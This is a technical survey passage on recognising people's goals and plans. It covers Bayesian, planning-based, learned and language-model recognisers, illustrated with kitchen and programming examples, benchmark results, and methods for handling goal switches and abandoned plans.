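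The simplest version of the model, with one fixed goal, correlated at 0.82 with people's ratings. A version that allowed one intermediate goal reached 0.93, and one that allowed the goal to change reached 0.97. A crude rule that considered only the dot's latest move did nearly as well, at 0.96. It failed mostly where the latest moves fitted two goals equally and only the earlier path could distinguish them.

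The simplest version, which could explain a detour only as noise, fitted best with b at 0.5, while the others needed 2 or more. If only a very low b fits a household's behaviour, the designer should therefore suspect that the model lacks some of the goals or errands people have. The experiments compare the model with people's guesses about cartoon dots, so the high correlations don't establish how often the model or the people would be right about a real cook.

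Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) asked people to infer goals in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. People relied most on actions, but timing and whether a goal was solvable also influenced them in some cases, especially when the actions revealed little about the goal. If a person fills the kettle and then stands looking at the shelves, the pause is evidence about their plan that a list of actions would omit.

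Baker and colleagues also used the posterior to predict what happens next by averaging the predictions for each goal. Tea and coffee both need a mug, so after the cupboard is opened, the probability that the person will need one is 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.96.

### When the person or the robot can't see everything

The cost calculation assumes that the person knows where everything is, but a guest might open the left-hand cupboard just to see whether the soup is there. Ramírez and Geffner (2011) dealt with this in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* by modelling what the person believes. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes someone who acts without knowing the exact state of the world and updates their beliefs as they look around.

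In one example, a man wants item A alone, item B alone or both, with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Item A is probably in drawer 1 and otherwise in drawer 2. Item B is most likely in drawer 2, with a 10 per cent chance of being in drawer 1. When he looks in the right drawer, he overlooks the item one time in five. An observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. He may have gone back because he wants A and missed it the first time, whereas going back would make no sense if he knew where everything was. The posterior probabilities are 0.53 for A alone, 0.31 for B alone and 0.16 for both.

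To calculate the likelihoods, the recogniser simulates thousands of runs for each goal, using the noisily rational choice rule. The likelihood is the share of runs that contain the observed actions in order. If 1,200 of 10,000 simulated searches for A contain them, the likelihood is 0.12. The method can also use silence as evidence. If the robot would certainly have heard the microwave but hasn't, it can disregard every simulated run in which the person has used the microwave.

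Ramírez and Geffner tried the method on a simulated cook making one of five dishes, with ingredients placed at random in two cupboards. The recogniser identified the dish in 73 per cent of cases when given 30 per cent of the actions, and in 95 per cent when given 70 per cent. Each answer took about a minute and a half, which is slow for a robot deciding whether to move a pan. The cook followed the same model that the recogniser used, which made the task easier than recognising a real person's plan.

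A robot may have the opposite problem, where the person knows where everything is but the robot can't see the person. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) describes a recogniser that tracks the probability of each combination of the person's position and goal. At each step, it predicts where someone with each goal would go next, then uses its sensors to correct the prediction, including when they detect nothing. In one example, an observer can place a single motion sensor. Placing it where the routes to both goals overlap reveals little, but placing it where it covers only one route is informative whether or not it goes off. In tests on a grid, tracking position and goal together worked significantly better than passive recognition.

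### Goals made of smaller tasks

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* brings Bayes' rule to the hierarchical task networks that Höller and colleagues used for symbolic recognition. It calculates a likelihood for each goal from a three-stage account of behaviour:

1. The person chooses a way to break down each task, with cheaper ways more probable under the same exponential rule.
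2. They carry out the resulting steps, picking at random among those currently possible. If filling the kettle and taking a mug are both possible, each has a probability of one half.
3. The robot sees some of those steps without knowing how far through the plan the person is.

Adding up the probabilities of every possible breakdown and order would take too long. The framework therefore divides the probability of one good plan that contains the observations by the probability of one good plan for the same goal without that requirement. A goal scores well if the observed actions are close to what someone pursuing it would have done anyway. A goal with a long plan that naturally fits the observed actions can therefore score higher than one with a shorter plan that requires the person to have gone out of their way.

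The tests used a kitchen with over 1,000 possible combinations of starters, main courses and desserts. After a fifth of the actions, the framework's top choice was right 10.5 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent for the symbolic recogniser. After four fifths, it was right about 80 per cent of the time, against 91 per cent for the symbolic recogniser. The test plans favour a recogniser that looks for the lowest-cost plan, because a cost-minimising planner produced them, and a simpler version of the framework based only on plan costs performed about as well as the symbolic recogniser. The framework's larger gains appear when it may give three answers and the symbolic recogniser only one, so they partly reflect the extra guesses.

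The framework should also handle actions that don't belong to the plan better. When the researchers added a splash of milk to a record of someone making spaghetti carbonara, the symbolic recogniser inferred that the person was also making vanilla pudding. In theory, the new framework would only lower the probability of carbonara. They couldn't test this because it requires a planner that can insert unrelated actions into a plan, and they didn't have one.

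### When the model is wrong

Masters and Vered identified 20 assumptions that researchers commonly make, often without saying so. One is that the person and the observer have the same model of the world. Suppose someone moved the tea bags from the left-hand cupboard to the counter, but the robot's model still places them in the cupboard. When the person opens the cupboard, the robot still calculates 0.72 for tea, and nothing in that result shows that its model is wrong. With the correct model, D for tea would be +2, and the posteriors would be 0.26 for tea, 0.64 for coffee and 0.10 for soup.

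Probabilistic recognition also assumes that people act more or less efficiently, but the recogniser usually judges efficiency by its own estimate of how hard each action is. Someone with a sore shoulder who avoids the high shelf may be making the best choice and still look irrational to it. Lowering b makes the recogniser count apparently inefficient actions less heavily against a plan, but it also weakens the evidence from people for whom its estimates are right.

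Masters and Vered warn that researchers use the word "noise" both for inefficient actions and for faulty observations of actions that didn't happen. The parameter b accounts only for inefficient actions. If the camera reports the wrong cupboard, the formula still assumes the observation is correct, so a recogniser for a real kitchen also needs an estimate of how often its sensors are wrong.

They also found that papers can be unclear about whether a method updates its priors after each observation. This can lead to double counting. If the robot takes 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04 as its new priors and then applies the formula again to the same cupboard door, tea rises to 0.83 without any new evidence. A recogniser that recalculates from the whole record should keep its original priors.

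### When the true goal is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides each goal's score by the total for all the goals on the list, so the posteriors sum to one even if the person wants something else. Suppose the person in the example wants coffee, but the designer left it off the list. The scores for tea and soup are still 0.440 and 0.024, so the robot gives tea a posterior of 0.440 / 0.464 = 0.95, which is higher than it would be if the list included coffee.

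This also happens in published tests. To save time, the 2026 hierarchical framework calculates posteriors for at most five candidates. After a fifth of the actions in the kitchen problems, the true meal was among those candidates only 22.3 per cent of the time. In nearly four out of five cases, the framework assigned all the probability to meals the person wasn't making. Masters and Vered mention goals outside a known set only as a subject for future work.

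A low total score can indicate that none of the listed goals explains the person's actions well, but dividing by the total hides this. Suppose the person takes a hot-water bottle out of the left-hand cupboard and fills it, using five actions that none of the listed goals needs. D is now 5 for both tea and coffee, and 7 for soup. The total score has fallen from 0.61 to less than 0.01, but the posterior for tea is still 0.60.

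A designer can add an entry for "other goal". A planner can't calculate a likelihood for a goal that nobody has described, so the designer has to choose one. Suppose "other" has a prior of 0.1, which reduces the remaining priors by a tenth, and a likelihood of 0.5 whatever the person does. When the person opens the cupboard, "other" gets a probability of 0.08, and tea gets 0.66 instead of the 0.72 it had without the new entry. After the hot-water bottle, "other" rises to 0.91, and the robot has good reason to stop assuming that the person is pursuing one of the listed goals.

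The "other" entry makes the recogniser less useful when the person does want tea. Like Kautz's Error plan, it predicts no particular steps, so the probability the robot can assign to the person needing a mug falls from 0.96 to 0.88. The entry also gains probability when someone pursues a listed goal in an unusual way. If the person opens the cupboard and then spends three actions warming a teapot, which isn't defined as useful in the domain, "other" gets 0.59 and tea only 0.25. Without the entry, tea would have had 0.60. A lower prior or likelihood for "other" would reduce this error, but the robot would then take longer to notice an unlisted goal such as the hot-water bottle.

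## Learning to recognise plans from recordings and with language models

Every method so far needs someone to write a plan library or planning domain. It may be impossible to write one that covers a household with its own habits or a programmer working across dozens of files. An assistant can instead learn from recordings of people pursuing known goals, or use a language model, which has learned a lot about ordinary tasks from text.

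*A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Paster Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) divides the methods that learn from data into two groups. The first group learns an approximate model of the environment and then runs an ordinary recogniser on it. This requires many varied recordings. If nobody uses the microwave in them, for example, the learned model will probably lack it. The second group infers the goal directly from the observations.

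### Classifying a sequence of actions

Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, built a recogniser of the second kind, GRNet. Its only observations are the names of the actions, and it works in four steps:

1. A neural network converts each action's name into a list of numbers that it has learned in training.
2. It reads these lists in order, keeping a running memory of earlier actions, and gives more weight to the actions that matter most.
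3. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every fact that could be part of a goal. A higher number means that the fact is more likely to be part of this person's goal.
4. For each candidate goal, GRNet adds up the numbers for its facts. It picks the goal with the highest total.

In one example, someone picks up block C, stacks it on B and picks up F. The first candidate goal is to have C on B and F on C. The network scores these facts 1.000 and 0.017, totalling 1.017. The second candidate, G on H and H on F, totals 0.003, so GRNet picks the first. Because the network scores facts instead of whole goals, a designer can change the list of candidates without retraining the network, provided the new goals use facts from the training data. But the totals aren't probabilities, and a goal with more facts can get a higher total because it has more scores to add.

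GRNet needs a lot of training data. Chiari and colleagues trained it on 55,000 examples for each of six planning domains. Each example paired a goal with between 30 and 70 per cent of the actions in a plan to reach it. When they used only a fifth of the examples in one domain, accuracy fell below 40 per cent. They generated the plans with a planner, which needs a model of the domain, although GRNet is meant to work without one. In a real kitchen, someone would have to record people making thousands of drinks and label the recordings.

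With enough data, GRNet is accurate and fast. After seeing 30 per cent of the actions, it identified the right goal between 53 and 77 per cent of the time, depending on the domain, compared with 39 to 69 per cent for Pereira and colleagues' landmark recogniser. It took 0.06 seconds per answer, compared with about 1.2 seconds for the landmark recogniser. However, it can't use an action that was missing from its training data, so adding a new microwave would require making new recordings and training a new network.

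### One learned policy for each goal

A second design learns how to reach each goal, then checks which goal's learned behaviour is most like the person's. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) do the learning by trial and error in a simulator. For each goal, a program gets a reward of 100 for reaching it and nothing otherwise. From these rewards, it estimates the value of every action in every state. This value shrinks by a tenth for each further step needed to reach the goal.

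Suppose tea and soup are each three steps away, and the person takes down a bowl. If the program has learned the values perfectly, this action has a value of 100 × 0.9² = 81 for soup and 100 × 0.9³ ≈ 73 for tea, because it wastes a step if the goal is tea. The simplest version of the recogniser adds up these values over all the observed actions and picks the goal with the highest total. Soup is now slightly ahead, but tea is still a candidate, whereas the optimal-plan test would have eliminated it.

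Another version turns the values into a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and measures how far the person's actions depart from it. Amado and colleagues tested both versions on three puzzles with four candidate goals each. When the recogniser had only a tenth of the plan, or about one action, the policy version identified the right goal in eight or nine problems out of ten. Ramírez and Geffner's probabilistic method included the right goal in its answer in at least nine out of ten, but often tied it with others.

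The policy version handled wasted steps less well. With half the plan visible, it got all ten block problems right, but only five after the researchers added two wasted actions and two to recover from them. The version that adds up values still got nine right. Both work better when given the state as well as the action. On a grid, for example, a step east could fit almost any goal if the person's position is unknown.

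This design replaces the hand-written model with a simulator, which may be just as hard to build for a kitchen. It also learns the program's way of reaching a goal, which may differ from the person's. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) addresses this by learning each policy from demonstrations. In its example, someone could reach the grocery by walking east and then north, or north and then east, but always goes north first to pass through a park. When this person sets off east, a recogniser that assumes people take efficient routes can't tell whether they are going to the grocery or to work, but one that has learned the habit infers work.

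The simplest version of GRAIL trains one network per goal by *behavioural cloning*, which means the network learns to predict what the demonstrator did in each state. To recognise a goal, GRAIL compares the observed actions with each network's predictions and picks the goal whose network has the smallest average squared error. Two other versions also train in a simulator, where they learn to produce behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the demonstrations.

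Elhadad and colleagues tested GRAIL on a small grid where the simulated walker had a habit like the one in the park example. Given between 20 and 40 per cent of the route, all three versions scored a perfect 1.0 on F₁, a measure that penalises both missed goals and wrong guesses. The 2022 method scored between 0.3 and 0.5. When the walker made needless turns, with six possible goals and 30 per cent of the route visible, cloning scored 0.84 and the 2022 method scored 0.57. With perfectly efficient walkers, cloning did slightly worse than the 2022 method.

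Cloning needed only seven demonstrations per goal on the grid and 150 per goal for a simulated robot arm, which makes it the most plausible of these designs for a household. If a person always warms the teapot before making tea, a few recordings could teach the robot that someone warming the teapot is probably about to make tea. But the tests used programmed habits, which were the same in training and testing. A real person's routine varies more, and a guest may have a different one.

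The 2022 method requires training another policy for each added goal. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the methods with no practical way to adapt to new goals. The paper also lists newer methods that can adapt. These learn about the environment first and receive the candidate goals later, for instance by training a single policy that takes the goal as an input.

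### Filling gaps for a planner

Learning can also support a planner instead of replacing it. Chiari and colleagues describe a 2020 system in which a neural network infers the states an observer missed, then passes the completed sequence to an ordinary model-based recogniser. If a robot sees someone fill the kettle, looks away, and next sees them pouring water into a mug, the network could infer that the kettle boiled and a tea bag went into the mug. The planner could then compare how efficiently the completed sequence leads to tea or coffee.

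The network can safely infer that the kettle was boiled, because both drinks need it. Inferring the tea bag is riskier. If the network adds it only because this person usually makes tea, and the recogniser also has a high prior for tea, the robot counts the same habit twice. A designer should therefore keep inferred observations separate from real ones, or give the inferred ones less weight.

*Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes the opposite arrangement, in which a planner calculates the cost of reaching each goal and a neural network learns to predict the goal from those costs. The network is meant to learn to correct for errors in the planner's model and for people who don't act optimally. A third hybrid, which Amado, Pereira and Meneguzzi published in 2023, recognises the goal and the plan together, according to *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*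 (2024).

### Language models as recognisers

A language model needs no recordings of the task. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models a planning domain, the initial state, a list of candidate goals and some of the observed actions. Each model had to assign the goals probabilities that summed to one, list the most likely goal or goals, and then explain its answer. An answer counted as correct if the list included the true goal.

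| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with all actions | Goals listed with 10% of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 99% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% | 0.1 |

GPT-OSS appears to beat landmarks when there is little evidence partly because it lists more goals. On average, 28 per cent of its list was correct at that point, counting failures as zero, compared with 39 per cent for landmarks. GPT-4o barely improved even when it had the whole plan, so its answers probably came mostly from general expectations about the task. Qwen often returned nothing.

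GPT-OSS's lead over GPT-5.4 is surprising because GPT-OSS is much smaller than the leading commercial models. It may have done better because it generated between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, while GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200. GPT-OSS took around two minutes per answer on the researchers' own computer, compared with about 16 seconds for GPT-5.4 and three for the landmark recogniser. Language models may be able to score higher than this, since stronger ones have come out and the prompt didn't mention that the list of actions might have gaps.

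The errors matter if an assistant acts on the probabilities. All four models were overconfident when given few actions. They gave less weight to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first goal. Their explanations also sometimes contradicted their scores. A designer could query the model several times, shuffling the candidate goals each time, to check whether the answer depends on their order.

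Models that can interpret video don't need someone to turn the scene into a list of actions. For *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected 3,477 recordings from 348 people wearing camera glasses. Participants followed scripts, and the model had to infer what the wearer wanted from a digital assistant. In one script, the wearer put an item in the recycling bin and then held up another, wanting the assistant to look up whether the second item was recyclable.

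When the models chose the goal from four options, the best, GPT-4.1, was right 88 per cent of the time. When it had to name the goal without options, it scored 0.55 out of 1, with half marks for borderline answers. Another language model marked the answers, and agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. A list of options therefore makes the task look much easier than it is for an assistant that has to work without one. The scripted recordings also make the task easier, because each one leads up to a moment when the wearer wants help.

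### Proposing goals and then weighing them

A language model can suggest goals that a designer didn't think of, while Bayes' rule is better at updating their probabilities as evidence comes in. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, combine the two to infer the goal of someone steering a robot arm with a joystick. They use a *particle filter*, which keeps a set of guesses about the person's goal, gives each a weight, and replaces the guesses as the situation changes.

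The language model receives a description of the scene and the goals already completed or rejected. It suggests goals many times in parallel, and the system groups suggestions that mean the same thing. It stops when

1 − (goals suggested only once / total suggestions) ≥ 0.95.

If the first 20 suggestions are tea 12 times, coffee seven times and watering a plant once, the result is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, so the system stops. It drops the plant suggestion and gives tea a starting weight of 12/19 = 0.63 and coffee 7/19 = 0.37.

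Each time the person moves the joystick, the system calculates how the robot would move if it were helping with each goal. It then multiplies each goal's weight by exp(β × (s + 1)). Here s is 1 if the person's movement and the robot's point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, and β sets how fast the weights change. Suppose β is 1, tea and coffee start with equal weights, and the person steers straight towards the tea bags, at right angles to the coffee. Tea's weight is multiplied by 7.39 and coffee's by 2.72. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 0.73 for tea and 0.27 for coffee.

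The robot starts to help when a goal's weight passes 0.8, so it would now help with tea. The robot contributes only a tenth of the arm's motion, so the person can overrule it. The system also caps every weight at 0.95 so that it never treats a goal as certain. If the person's movement doesn't point even partly towards any of the goals, the robot stops helping and the language model suggests new ones. A system with a fixed list of goals can't recover this way when the true goal is missing.

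The stopping rule's weakness is that it estimates how likely the language model is to repeat an earlier suggestion, which may have little to do with what the person could want. If the model never suggests a hot-water bottle, the estimate can be 0.95 or higher with the true goal missing. The starting weights also reflect how often the model suggests a goal, so a household robot should adjust them using its own counts.

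Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks, and 11 preferred it to three alternatives, including steering the arm without help. They succeeded about as often as they did without help and took about as long, but spent less of that time using the joystick. When the robot had no stored skills for a task, they had to do everything themselves the first time, and the robot then wrote code to help on later attempts. A joystick gives the robot unusually direct evidence, since the person is telling it which way to move many times a second. A robot that only watches someone cook would need another way to calculate the likelihoods.

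### Real and simulated programming sessions

Good recordings of people at work are hard to get, so researchers often use a language model to simulate them. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, tested whether simulated recordings are a good substitute. They recorded 1,246 experienced developers for three consecutive days as they worked on their own projects. A code editor extension logged 4.63 million events, including edits, cursor movements, file views and terminal commands. For each real recording, a language model simulated one of the same length, based on the developer's job, experience and tools.

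The simulated developers mostly edited code and moved between files. In the real recordings, about 40 per cent of events were cursor selections and 13 per cent were switches between views, because people spend a lot of time reading before they change anything. Real events also came in bursts, with about a tenth of a second between events and tens of seconds between bursts, while simulated events were typically about a second apart.

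Real developers also took more detours. One developer fixing a crash in a login function opened a configuration file and a README, went back, added a check, undid it and wrote a different one. A simulated developer opened the right file, made the change, added a test and ran it. An assistant trained on simulated sessions might mistake the real developer's detour for a switch to another task.

Li and colleagues turned the real recordings into a test called ProCodeBench. The assistant sees a stretch of activity and must say what the developer intends to do. In one case, a developer copies a note about retrying failed requests, writes a function that retries them, and opens the files that make requests. The reference answer is that the developer wants to use the new function in those files. A language model judges whether the assistant's answer means the same as the reference answer.

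Given only the recorded activity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of seven models, with 13.6 per cent correct on its first attempt and 24.4 per cent within five attempts. GPT-5.4 got 6.6 per cent on its first attempt. Letting a model search the rest of the project helped. GPT-5.4 rose to 35.6 per cent with the best search method, while the other three models tested this way reached 15 to 17 per cent. The systems that searched used an average of 23 tool calls per prediction, so the developer may have moved on before the prediction is ready.

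Edits were by far the most useful evidence. Without them, Claude's score fell from 13.6 to 4.2 per cent. Removing cursor selections or view switches lowered the scores of the two stronger models but slightly raised the weakest model's score, which suggests that a model must be more capable to benefit from this noisier evidence.

The low scores partly reflect how the predictions were graded. A language model inferred the reference answers from the recordings and two experts corrected them, but nobody asked the developers what they intended. An assistant also gets no credit for predicting a different step that the developer would have welcomed. Li and colleagues suggest that simulated tests overestimate performance, because published scores on them are much higher. But those tests used different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from simulation.

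Their training experiment is more direct. They trained three small language models in different ways and tested them all on real recordings:

| Training | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4-9B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Simulated only | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Real only | 5.8% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Simulated, then real | 7.6% | 6.5% | 5.2% |

All three models got worse when trained on simulated data alone, but improved when trained on simulated data and then real data. Someone building an assistant can therefore use simulated recordings to reduce the number of real ones needed, but should always finish training on real recordings and test on them too. Other researchers can't reuse the real recordings, which may contain companies' private code, but they can apply to have their systems scored on them.

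### Choosing a design

| Design | Data needed | Adding a goal | Speed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRNet | 55,000 examples per domain | Easy if its facts are already in the training data | 0.06 seconds | A goal |
| Policy learned by trial and error | A simulator and 500 practice runs per goal | Train another policy | Fast once trained | A goal |
| GRAIL with cloning | 7 to 150 demonstrations per goal in tests | Record and train again | Fast once trained | A goal |
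| Language model with a list of goals | None for the task | Add it to the list | About 10 seconds to 10 minutes, depending on the model | Probabilities and an explanation |
| Particle filter | None for goals; the person's corrections improve its help | The language model suggests it | Updates as the person moves | Weighted goals and help with the likeliest |

None of these studies shows that its scores are *calibrated*, meaning that goals given a probability of 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. GRNet and GRAIL don't produce probabilities, and Elhadad and colleagues leave calibrated scores to future work. The particle filter's weights sum to one, but they depend on β. With β at 2 instead of 1, the same joystick movement would have given tea a weight of 0.93. Before a robot uses a threshold such as 0.8, its designer should check that threshold against recordings of the people the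 robot will help.

Most of these designs also infer only the person's goal, which isn't enough to avoid disrupting the plan. A learned policy could predict the next action, then the one after that, but this requires a way to predict how each action changes the kitchen. A language model can write out the remaining steps, but they may be wrong. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) found that models came close to human accuracy at inferring a camera wearer's goal from video, but were less accurate than people at predicting what the wearer would do next.

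For familiar routines, a designer can combine a learned recogniser with a short plan library. The recogniser learns which habits suggest that a person is making tea, and the library lists what they still need, including an unused mug. This is harder in programming, where few tasks follow a fixed routine. An assistant might correctly predict that a developer is about to use a new retry function in several files, and still disrupt the plan by renaming the function first.

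## Keeping up when people switch, pause or make mistakes

The developer who opened a configuration file and a README before fixing a login function had one goal throughout, but pursued it inefficiently. Other people drop a task for a better one, do two jobs at once, or stop to answer the phone. Most of the recognisers described so far make little allowance for this behaviour, because they combine the evidence from every action as if a single goal had produced it all and treat each inefficient step as evidence against that goal.

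Suppose a person is well into making tea, finds there is no milk, and decides to have black coffee instead. The robot's evidence for tea was sound when collected, but it now makes the robot slower to recognise coffee. Shamir and colleagues point out that the standard definition of goal recognition assumes a fixed set of goals. Their "dynamic" version lets that set change between problems, but it doesn't cover a person who changes goal halfway through a plan.

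### When the goal changes

The usual remedy is to allow, before each Bayesian update, for the chance that the person has switched goals since their last action. *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021) does this for someone steering a remote robot. In its model, the person keeps the same goal with probability 1 − Δ and switches to each of the other N − 1 goals with probability Δ/(N − 1). If Δ is 0.1 and the goals are tea, coffee and soup, a person who wanted tea a moment ago still wants it with probability 0.9, and wants coffee or soup with probability 0.05 each.

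Suppose tea and coffee are the only possible goals, and the robot gives tea a probability of 0.999 when the person switches to coffee. Each action after the switch has a probability of 0.8 if the goal is coffee and 0.1 if it is tea. A recogniser that assumes the goal is fixed starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of tea and divides them by eight at every action. The odds fall to about 125, 16, 2 and then 0.24 to 1, so coffee becomes more likely than tea only at the fourth action.

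With Δ at 0.1, the recogniser first moves a tenth of each goal's probability to the other. Tea falls to 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.8992, and coffee rises to 0.1008. Multiplying by the likelihoods gives scores of 0.0899 and 0.0806, so coffee is already at 0.47. It takes the lead at the second action:

| Actions since the change | Belief in coffee, fixed goal | Δ = 0.01 | Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
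| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The drawback is that the recogniser can never be certain. With Δ at 0.1, its belief in either goal is at most 0.9 just before each new action. Its belief in tea levels off at about 0.984 even over a long run of actions that are each eight times more likely if the goal is tea, so it could never have reached 0.999 on evidence like this.

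The switching recogniser also reacts more to a single odd action than the fixed-goal recogniser does. If it gives tea a probability of 0.984, one action that looks like coffee-making puts coffee narrowly ahead, at 0.504. The same action would only lower the fixed-goal recogniser's probability for tea from 0.999 to 0.992. If the next action fits tea again, the switching recogniser's probability for tea rises to 0.89, but by then the robot may have put the tea bags away.

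The right Δ depends on how often the recogniser updates. A 10 per cent chance of switching at each action might suit an indecisive cook. But if a robot applies the same chance at each update and updates ten times a second, it gives the person only a 35 per cent chance of going one second without switching. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) ties the probability of keeping an intention to a set interval between updates. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* (2022) assigns some probability to tasks the person has already done, because they may have to repeat one if the robot fails at its part.

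*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) compared four methods on a moving target that changed its goal twice. All four found the first goal. After the first change, the two methods that could adapt to a new goal soon identified it, but the other two failed to react.

Using a constant Δ means assuming that a switch is equally likely at every moment. *GUIDER 2.0* (2026), a system for people operating a mobile robot, instead uses a learned detector to find signs of a switch in the movement. The detector estimates whether the operator changed their mind within the last half second. The system separately updates its estimate of which target the operator now wants.

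### Working out which earlier actions still count

Someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad and now wants a stew has already done part of the work for the stew. After a switch, a recogniser therefore shouldn't keep all of its earlier evidence or throw all of it away. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, designed a cooking robot to deal with this. The person and the robot take turns, and the robot works as follows:

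1. It keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each a different guess about which ones still matter. It adds every new action to all of them.
2. It compares the subsets with a store of ways to make each recipe. If at least one subset fits a recipe, it assumes the goal is unchanged. If none does, it infers a switch.
3. After a switch, it builds new subsets around the latest action. It discards the actions that few recipes use first, since these are the least likely to be useful for the new goal.
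4. It looks a few turns ahead and chooses an action that helps with many of the recipes still possible. Nobody can repeat an action, so this leaves the person with steps that differ between recipes and reveal which one they want.

The main test used 30 recipes, which give 870 ordered pairs of a first and second goal. Ghose and colleagues ran each pair three times with three kinds of simulated cook. One kept the same goal, one switched once at random, and one switched once and had a 10 per cent chance of a mistake at each step. Without mistakes, a session took 28.7 steps on average.

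They compared the robot's method mainly with Recursive Bayesian, a 2018 method by Jain and Argall that allows for a change of goal before each update, much as in the tea and coffee example. When the cook kept one goal, both methods made their last wrong guess about halfway through. When the cook switched goals, with or without mistakes, the new method identified the second recipe sooner, made its last wrong guess earlier and wasted fewer steps.

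Ghose and colleagues also tried both methods on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the only participant. The researcher began a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait, using the same opening actions and switching at the same moment each time. The new method detected the switch when the yogurt went into a glass instead of the blender. The recursive Bayesian method performed poorly until the final step. The test shows that the robot can work with a person, but not how well it would work with people who don't already know the system.

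The simulation is stronger evidence, but the two methods differ in both how they use past actions and how the robot chooses its own, so the results don't show how much each difference contributes. The simulated cooks also switched only once, and only to recipes the robot knew. The rules prevent anyone from waiting or repeating an action, so the method hasn't been tested with a cook who pauses to think or redoes a step. The method takes two to five seconds to choose each action, which is acceptable when people take turns but slow for a shared worktop.

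### Two plans at once

A person who puts bread in the toaster while the kettle heats is making both tea and toast. A recogniser that allows only one goal at a time would infer a switch to toast, then a switch back to tea when the person reaches for a mug. Before it infers the switch back, the robot might tidy the mug away.

Goldman and colleagues avoid this by letting a person start with a set of plans. The pending actions then include the next steps of every plan, such as taking a mug and putting in the bread. Carrying out a step of one plan leaves the steps of the others pending. However, the recogniser then has to consider combinations of goals. Three goals can combine in seven ways, and ten in 1,023.

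The same actions can also belong to either of two plans. In the space station example, an operator opens panel 1 and starts a generator, either to get more power or as the first steps towards raising the oxygen level. The oxygen plan has one more step, starting the oxygen generator. If the operator carries on with other work without taking that step, the power plan becomes more likely. Earlier recognisers couldn't use this kind of evidence because they had no way to represent that an action had not happened yet.

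The model can account for circumstances, so a recent drop in oxygen makes the oxygen plan more probable from the start. It also allows for actions that aren't part of a larger plan. Operators often glance at the instruments when they have nothing else to do, so a glance at the temperature doesn't necessarily mean they plan to raise it.

### Paused and abandoned plans

Missing steps can also indicate that a person has given up on a plan. Geib and Goldman, in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment* (2003), described detecting this as an open problem that mattered for any real system. A recogniser that never closes a plan accumulates open plans and slows down as it searches for ways to complete them all. Geib and Goldman's patent application, *Recognition plan/goal abandonment* (2003), explains their method for detecting abandonment in detail.

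A complete solution would allow for the person dropping any combination of their goals after every action. With n open goals, that makes 2ⁿ possibilities each time, and someone would have to supply a probability for each. Geib and Goldman use a shortcut. They assume that the person still has the goal, and calculate the probability that none of their recent actions would have contributed to it:

(1 − m₁/p₁) × (1 − m₂/p₂) × … × (1 − mₖ/pₖ).

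Here k is the number of actions since the last one that served the goal. For each of these k actions, p is the number of pending actions and m is the number of those that would serve the goal. The formula assumes that the person is equally likely to choose any pending action. If the result falls below a threshold, the recogniser marks the goal as abandoned and removes its steps from the pending set.

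Suppose a person has switched on the kettle and begun washing up. At each step, they are equally likely to take a mug for the tea or wash another plate. Each plate they wash halves the probability of seeing no tea action if they still intend to make tea, from 0.5 after the first plate to 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 and 0.03. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot concludes after the fifth plate that the person has given up on tea. It needs more evidence when the person has more other things to do. If there are four pending actions and only one is for tea, the robot needs to see 11 other actions before it reaches the same conclusion.

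This result is the probability of the person's behaviour if they still want tea, not the probability that they still want it. To estimate the probability that the person has abandoned the goal, Geib and Goldman add up the probabilities of the explanations of the person's actions that mark the goal as abandoned, then divide by the total for all explanations.

The formula can handle some kinds of waiting. If the mug and tea bag are ready but the water is still cold, no tea step is pending, so m is 0 and the washing-up doesn't count against the tea plan. But the result changes only when the person acts, so an hour on the phone has no effect, while quickly washing five plates closes the plan. The formula also treats all pending actions as equally likely, which is unrealistic because someone who has started washing up will often finish the pile first. Goldman and colleagues had suggested that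 an action could become more likely the longer it is pending, which would make its long absence count for more.

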